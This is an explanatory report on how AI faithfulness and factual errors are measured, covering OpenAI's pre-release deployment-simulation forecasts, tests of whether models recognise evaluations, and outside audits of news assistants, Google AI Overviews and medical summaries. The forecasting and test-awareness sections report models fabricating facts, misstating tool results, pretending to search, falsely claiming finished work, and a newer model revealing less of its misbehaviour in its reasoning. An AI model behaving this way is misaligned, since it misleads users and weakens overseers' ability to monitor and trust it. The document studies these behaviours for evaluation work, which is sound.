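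OpenAI also ran GPT-5 with browsing on public test sets: the FActScore biographies and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places or concepts. OpenAI reports that the reasoning version made errors in 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims on these sets, about a fifth of its rate on ChatGPT prompts. The public sets also made the improvement over o3 look larger. GPT-5 made over five times fewer errors than o3 on them, but only 2.8 times fewer on ChatGPT prompts. Some of the difference may come from the judging, since OpenAI used a different procedure for the public sets, with o3 as the judge.

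OpenAI could already compare a test with real use for one behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, so the test had predicted the size of the change fairly well. OpenAI gave no such comparison for factual errors.

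### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a general method for making such forecasts and checking them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
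3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the existing list, and add any that seem important.
4. Use a judge model to count how often each kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a company's revenue and then asked how fast the revenue was growing. The replay keeps both questions and the first answer, and GPT-5.4 answers the second question. The user never sees this reply, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much.

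Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the reasoning versions of these models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5 judged whether the last reply of each conversation showed any of 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include several ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished unfinished work.

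The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers registered publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes, which cover the second and third weeks after release, until 21 April. The researchers therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but OpenAI didn't have these forecasts when it decided to release the model.

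After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One understated how well a rival method performed, and the other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. The results below include the corrections.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One relies on the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The other uses the rate of each behaviour in the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

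The hard prompts cover nine categories of forbidden content. Over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, that gives 27 changes in production rates, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, compared with seven for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any on those prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, so neither was much better than chance.

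The result is good evidence that ordinary conversations predict real use better than deliberately difficult ones do. But none of those nine categories involves a source, so the result doesn't show whether simulation would predict unfaithful answers better than a benchmark like FACTS Grounding would. Across all the tracked categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

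Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are always much rarer than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. The correlation between GPT-5.2's rates and GPT-5.4's is about 0.87, so assuming that nothing would change would have worked almost as well.

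OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change in rates also gave a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

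loss = −[*k* × log *p* + (*N* − *k*) × log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

*N* is the number of replies checked, *k* is the number in which the judge found the behaviour, and *p* is the forecast rate. A lower loss is better. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the no-change assumption's (p-value = 0.66), so the study does not support the hypothesis.

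Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison is a little generous to simulation, because the no-change assumption must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. Simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less.

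### Fabricated facts, tool results and pretended searches

The formula gives extra weight to common behaviours. The three categories that affected the result most are also relevant to how faithfully a model represents its sources. The table lists their rates per 100,000 replies, along with those of two other ways of misleading a user.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
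|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstated tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Pretended searches | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| False claims of finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |

Misstated tool results are the closest of these to unfaithfulness, because the output of a program the model has run is a source, just as a fetched web page is. The model either misreports what a tool returned or invents a result and attributes it to a tool. The rate of these errors more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the outcome. A developer with this forecast could have looked for the cause before release, but would have had no warning of the increase from the previous model's rate alone.

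The forecast was much worse for fabricated facts, which are claims the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates that they aren't. The forecast implied that fabrication would fall by half from GPT-5.2's actual rate, but it rose by a fifth. The predicted rate was about 1,270 cases per million replies, and the actual rate was about 3,220.

OpenAI's largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum but acts as if it had looked something up. A user may therefore believe that a web page supports the number. OpenAI predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

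The same behaviour is also the best evidence that replays can reveal something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it as a category beforehand. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before users did. However, this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search might miss rarer ones.

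### Errors caused by the replay

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched those in real use, so any difference in error rates had to come from the replay. They also compared this replay with one in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, where any difference had to come from the conversations.

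The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think the replay was inaccurate mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

Tool calls are harder to replay. If a user asked for an exchange rate in January, a replay in March may fetch a page with a different rate, or the page may be gone. The model may then misbehave more or less often than it would have in January. This is a particular problem for faithfulness tests, because the page is the source. A model that correctly summarises a short, clear page in the replay could still have misread the long, confusing one that the user's search returned.

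Replaying actions with live tools would also be dangerous, because an unreleased model might delete real files or leak data. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

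To measure realism, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without those aids, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated continuation 42% and 42.6% of the time, respectively. These simulations were still fairly convincing, but the judge identified the real continuation somewhat more often than chance.

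Another remedy is to compare simulations of the old and new models. If the replay halves the rate of some behaviour for every model, the ratio between the two is still correct. OpenAI used this approach for the results on rises and falls in the nine forbidden-content categories. It did so again in the system card for GPT-5.6, where it forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5.

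A forecast is only useful as a check if someone later compares it with the actual error rates. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer make a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize this comparison in future system cards.

Production rates also drift without a new model. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week during a single release than it changed from one release to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI sometimes updates a model's standing instructions after release and people use ChatGPT differently at different times. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Because of the drift, even an accurate forecast for a model's first month may not hold a few months later.

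### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models and compared the rates with those in real use.

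Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is a respectable result for conversations that were two or three years old. The researchers even found GPT-5.1 pretending to search when they tested it on WildChat, at a rate similar to the one in real use.

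Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where the method fails. Across five models and 19 categories, the correlation between WildChat rates and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, meaning models that use tools and work through several steps. These six include all five behaviours in the table above, so WildChat is least reliable for the categories most relevant to how models represent sources.

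This is because few of the conversations would have led a model to search the web and report what it found. About two-thirds of the sample contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections with longer conversations and more tool use.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the judge couldn't see it, the average error for misleading and other misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the model was uncertain in the first place.

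An outsider can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically. Both rankings may reflect general quality, including how often a model makes things up, more than any specific risk. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking.

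### Whether models recognise a test

A score from before release is a poor forecast if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed it complete records of its own work, without saying where they came from, and asked whether each came from a test.

| Records | Called a test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
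|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 100% | 1.5% |
| Tests for deceptive scheming | 100% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

In every group of ordinary tests, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

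A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. Two of the scheming tests, "Literature QA" and "Long-document verification", resemble the tasks in a faithfulness benchmark, judging by their names. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified almost all of the records from these two as tests. But in about 300 attempts at each, it never wrote in its reasoning about a test of its alignment or about how anyone would grade or monitor it. This is weak but reassuring evidence for benchmarks like FACTS Grounding. If a model reads a document less carefully in real use than in a benchmark, recognition of the test is probably not the main reason.

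Newer models may be more likely to recognise replayed tasks as tests. When OpenAI replayed employees' Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI checked whether this could explain why Astra misbehaved less. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all 54,218 tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Its better behaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness expressed in its reasoning, though unexpressed awareness could still have had an effect.

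### What the forecasts miss about documents

The study excluded conversations with attached files, because the software for replaying conversations couldn't handle them. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. These exclusions remove a large part of the work in which faithfulness matters most, such as answering questions about an uploaded contract or summarising an internal report. The only sources left are text that users pasted into the chat and pages that the model fetched.

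The definition of "fabricated facts" is also narrower than it sounds, because the judge looks for conflicts between the model's reply and its own reasoning and doesn't compare the reply with a source. Suppose a report gives a company's loss as £4 million, and the model misreads it as a profit. The same error will appear in its reasoning and its reply, so the judge has no conflict to flag. If the model instead notes in its reasoning that it can't find the figure and then gives one anyway, the judge should catch it.

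Most errors are probably sincere. The judge found fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, while 4.8% of GPT-5's responses in August 2025 contained a major factual error. The models and samples differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the forecasts in this category cover only a small fraction of the false statements users encounter.

Relying on the model's reasoning to detect fabricated facts may become a bigger problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. If later models stop writing down their doubts, the measured rate of fabricated facts will fall even if they fabricate just as often.

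The judge can also mislabel replies, as the judges in FACTS Grounding did, and checking a forecast after release won't reveal this, because the same judge produces both figures. OpenAI says that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even if their rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact, and that the judge catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 200 others. The measured rate is 280 per 100,000. If a new model fabricates facts twice as often, the judge catches 160 and still wrongly flags about 200, for a total of 360. Fabrication has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by only 29%, and a forecast of 360 would still appear correct.

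A direct test of faithfulness could use the same replays. A developer would keep the pages the model fetched, have a judge compare each claim in the reply with those pages, and repeat the measurement after release. People would need to label a sample of replies from both periods, and the software would have to handle attached files.

OpenAI's more recent system cards don't fill this gap. The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards no longer include an error rate for representative prompts. They report only on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also lists only this test under that heading. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in normal use.

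This kind of test can also overstate a new model's improvement, because it consists of cases in which older models failed. A new model that is no more accurate overall will tend to avoid many of those errors while making others elsewhere. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol would fit this pattern, since it repeated user-flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did but made only slightly fewer factual errors in total.

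## Audits of released assistants on news and search results

OpenAI can measure error rates in its own users' conversations, but outsiders can only question a released product and check its answers. Researchers have done this on a large scale for news assistants and for Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of many search pages. These products find their own sources, so an answer can go wrong before the model starts writing.

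### Journalists rate four assistants

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". In each prompt, the broadcasters also told the assistant to use their own sources where possible.

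The broadcasters had 271 journalists rate the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The results cover 2,709 responses. For each criterion, a journalist chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. The criteria were:

- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do direct quotations match the cited source?
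- Sourcing: do the sources provided support the claims?
- Opinion: does the response separate opinion from fact?
- Editorialising: does it add a point of view and attribute it to the broadcaster?
- Context: does it tell a non-expert enough to understand the answer?

The sourcing and quotation ratings measure faithfulness, because the journalist compares the response with its source. The general accuracy rating measures factuality. Copilot failed on accuracy when it named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

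Overall, 45% of responses had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. The table shows the share with a significant problem, with some figures calculated from the published counts.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
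| Quotations (responses that had any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini did far worse than the other assistants overall, yet it had the fewest significant factual errors. Its main problem was sourcing. In 42% of its responses it gave no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing problem in the audit. It also tended to name a broadcaster without linking to it. In one answer it credited several points to CBC News but listed five sources, none from CBC. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

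The 45% rate of misrepresentation in the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is overstated because it also counts correct answers without links. Another figure in the report is closer to a rate of unfaithfulness: among responses that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% had a significant inaccuracy or altered quotation in the material credited to that broadcaster.

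Some of the changes to quotations were subtle. In a BBC article about a strike in Birmingham, a union leader spoke of "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity misquoted as "drastic pay reductions". The same answer included two more quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere.

Omissions could mislead just as badly. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and found an effect in 25 of those, or 86%.

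The share of responses with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Assistants may be worse in some languages, and some journalists may have rated more strictly. Project teams checked every rating of "significant", but the report doesn't give a figure for how often two journalists agreed when rating the same response.

### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. In the BBC's own ratings alone, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, and missing context from 22% to 13%.

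The overall drop is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. Gemini accounted for much of it, improving from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. The six-point change in accuracy, however, could easily be chance with so few responses.

The test had also changed. The broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. Assistants handle such stories badly, so this could explain some of the improvement. But the first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. If that switch had any effect, it probably made the later results worse.

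No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

The broadcasters left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show one for their questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied these overviews in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims.

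They collected popular searches from the US version of Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. A program typed each one into Google from a fresh browser profile, so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 65% of the time, and other searches less than 10%. Just over half of all searches were about sport.

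A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into separate claims, about 13 on average, and rewrote them so that each made sense by itself. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited, except social media and video sites, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
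| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. The name "omitted" is confusing, because these claims are extrinsic errors, not omissions. The "incorrect" claims are intrinsic errors. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. "Ambiguous" claims are harder to blame on the model. Two cited pages gave different release years for the film *Good Grief*, so either year would have contradicted one of them.

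In 42% of Overviews, every claim had support. If errors were independent, about 22% of responses with 13 claims would be fully supported, so unsupported claims evidently cluster in some Overviews. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

### How good was the checker?

Two annotators validated the first step by checking the claims extracted from 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, so about a sixth of what those Overviews asserted never reached the checker. If the missed facts were more or less reliable than the rest, the 11.0% would be inaccurate.

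For the second step, the annotators re-examined 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". This is good evidence that the checker rarely raised false alarms, but weaker evidence that it caught most errors. The annotators examined only 40 of the 87,204 claims that it had passed, and found that it had been too generous on two of them.

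Xu and colleagues don't say whether those two claims lacked support or merely had weaker support than the checker indicated. If both lacked support, 5% of the passed claims would be unsupported, which would raise the total from 11.0% to about 15.5% and put the checker's false acceptance rate at nearly 30%. A larger sample of passed claims would settle this.

Other problems inflated the rate. The researchers couldn't read the social media and video pages that some Overviews cited, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages, hours or days later, so the checker marked the old temperatures as wrong. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of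 claims passed.

Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly to this study.

### Finding the page and writing from it

An AI search tool can fail by fetching the wrong page or by misrepresenting the right one, and a third audit found clear examples of both. The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that makes a hallucination detector, to test AI Overviews on more than 4,000 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark.

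One question was when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google found the organisation's website, which lists Ma, but the Overview said there was no record of his joining, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the newspaper's article. Google made another writing error on a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. It found the right tourism page but named the wrong river, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

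Someone asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and Google's AI Overview wrongly answered 1987. The problem was retrieval. The Overview cited a Facebook post without the date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

An answer that is faithful to its source can also be false because someone planted false information there. The BBC presenter Thomas Germain published a blog post about a hot dog eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google was repeating his claim.

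Suppose a search tool fetches the right page 90% of the time and represents the fetched page faithfully 95% of the time. If the two are independent, 85.5% of its answers (0.90 × 0.95) faithfully represent the right page.

| | Faithful to the page | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right page | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Wrong page | 9.5% | 0.5% |

A benchmark that supplies the document, such as FACTS Grounding, would score this tool at 95%. An audit that compares answers with the cited pages would also score it at 95%, because a faithful account of the wrong page passes. Only an audit that also checks whether the page was the right one would score it at 86%. The developer would gain more by improving retrieval than by improving the writing, since perfect retrieval would raise the 86% to 95%, compared with 90% for perfect writing.

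Retrieval errors and writing errors probably aren't independent in practice. In FaithEval, models often made up an answer when the passage didn't contain one. Suppose the tool is faithful only 60% of the time when it has the wrong page. It would then score 91.5% on the audit of cited pages, and nearly half of its unfaithful answers would come from bad retrieval, although they would look like writing errors.

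A developer can separate retrieval failures from misrepresentation of sources by saving every fetched page, having people mark whether it contains the answer, and scoring faithfulness separately for pages that do and pages that don't. Outsiders can do this only roughly, because they can see which pages a product cites but not everything the model received.

Assistants may also retrieve different sources in an audit than in ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted these blocks for the test. An ordinary user asking the same question a month later might have received an answer based on poorer sources.

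### Why audits and leaderboards disagree

The model behind a product can do well on a leaderboard while the product does badly in an audit. During the broadcasters' study, the Gemini app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash had outscored GPT-4o on the first version of FACTS Grounding, but the Gemini app had significant sourcing problems three times as often as ChatGPT. FACTS Grounding doesn't test whether a model links to the page it used.

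The choice of questions matters at least as much. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In the spring study, 94.8% of claims for health searches were supported.

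Google's product is unlikely to have got so much worse in five months. The spring study had only 74 health Overviews, all for popular searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. The studies also checked statements differently. Agnoli and colleagues used a small detector made by Oumi and corrected the result for its errors, which they estimated from 100 hand-labelled statements. Their measure resembled citation recall but left out statements without a citation. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview.

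Grounding in the September study was also unrelated to whether doctors' criteria rated the answer as accurate.

The studies also use different units. The spring study's 11% is a share of claims, while the journalists' 45% is a share of responses, covers several kinds of problem and excludes minor ones. Another early audit, by Columbia University's Tow Center, found AI search tools wrong more than 60% of the time when they cited news (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*). Subtracting any of these numbers from 100 does not give a score comparable with those on Vectara's leaderboard.

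Products also change without notice. Oumi tested AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers with at least some unsupported content rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from roughly 54% to 40%. By the time the broadcasters published their report in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Even an unchanged product can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart. Auditors therefore need many questions, and ideally several attempts at each.

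### Google's objections and the auditors' replies

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version.

That reasonably answers the first objection but not the second, because the corrected version consists of about a quarter of the same questions. The spring study is more informative here, since it used searches that were popular. It found support for 89% of claims, compared with 67% in Oumi's February test. Google's objection therefore seems partly right, although the spring sample isn't representative either, because it leaves out the many rare searches that never trend.

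Some of the gap also comes from Oumi's stricter check, which compared each Overview only with the passages that Google had highlighted on the cited pages. A claim with support elsewhere on the same page could therefore fail. Oumi admits that Google may give its model more text than the highlighted passages.

Critics also asked how one AI model can reliably check another. Oumi answered that it had measured its detector's errors by hand and allowed for them. That is the right method, but Oumi's example uses only 25 accurate Overviews, too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for building such detectors.

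The broadcasters compete with the assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names from the journalists prevented them from favouring one assistant over another, but not from judging all four too harshly. A developer could also object that few users would ask an assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources, as the test prompts did. The EBU and BBC accept that this request may have led Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used. In response to the more general charge of unfairness, they say they ignored difficulty when selecting questions and didn't try to trip the assistants up.

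In July 2026, Google again objected that test questions were unrealistic, this time in response to a report on child safety by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Google called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*).

Outsiders can't fully answer this objection, because only Google knows what people type into its search box. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader notes that Google disputed Oumi's findings without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own, and argues that companies working at this scale should pay for independent audits. Google could let outside raters check its answers to a random sample of real searches. OpenAI published forecasts for ChatGPT and compared them with real traffic after release, which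 suggests that a developer can publish such figures without publishing its users' conversations.

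## Medical summaries: journal papers and patient records

A medical summary can pass a claim-by-claim check and still mislead a doctor. It may report a trial's result correctly but omit which patients took part, or describe a patient's notes accurately but leave out the one that matters. Researchers have studied the first problem in summaries of journal papers and the second in tools that hospitals use on patients' records.

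### Conclusions broader than the study

Suppose a paper reports, "In this trial, patients who took the drug improved more than patients who took a placebo", and a model summarises this as "The drug improves outcomes." The paper's sentence describes particular people over a particular period, while the summary makes a claim about the drug in general. An evaluator who asks whether the paper supports that claim will probably say yes, since the drug did work in the trial. But the trial may have excluded patients with kidney disease, and a doctor treating such a patient can't tell that from the summary.

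Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden conclusions in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*.

Two experts classified the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

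- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
- It gave a result in the present tense, which extends the result beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing a treatment.

A summary overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original text did not.

In one abstract, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. That sentence omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the body mass index. A claim-by-claim checker might flag "safe", but it would probably accept "effective" because the drug did control blood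 sugar.

The table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a generalised conclusion. Twenty percent of the abstracts already had one. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
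| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculate each model's rate of overgeneralisation by subtracting the abstracts' own rate, which was 20%. For ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, the result ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the prompt.

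Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude worse, and DeepSeek's share nearly doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something find it harder not to. A more specific instruction, such as to report results in the past tense and specify which patients were studied, might work better. They recommend that developers have their products request the past tense automatically.

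Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The cleanest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which ran with the same settings. The share of summaries with generalised conclusions rose from 51% for the older model to 89% for the newer one. The newer OpenAI models ran through the ChatGPT website and the older ones in the table through a programming interface, so different settings may explain part of the change between them. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Temperature controls randomness, and ChatGPT users can't normally change it.

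Claude performed best, and none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts in the main analysis. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 medical abstracts and narrowed those of only two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It seems to have had a milder form of the other models' tendency to broaden conclusions.

### Human summaries of the same articles

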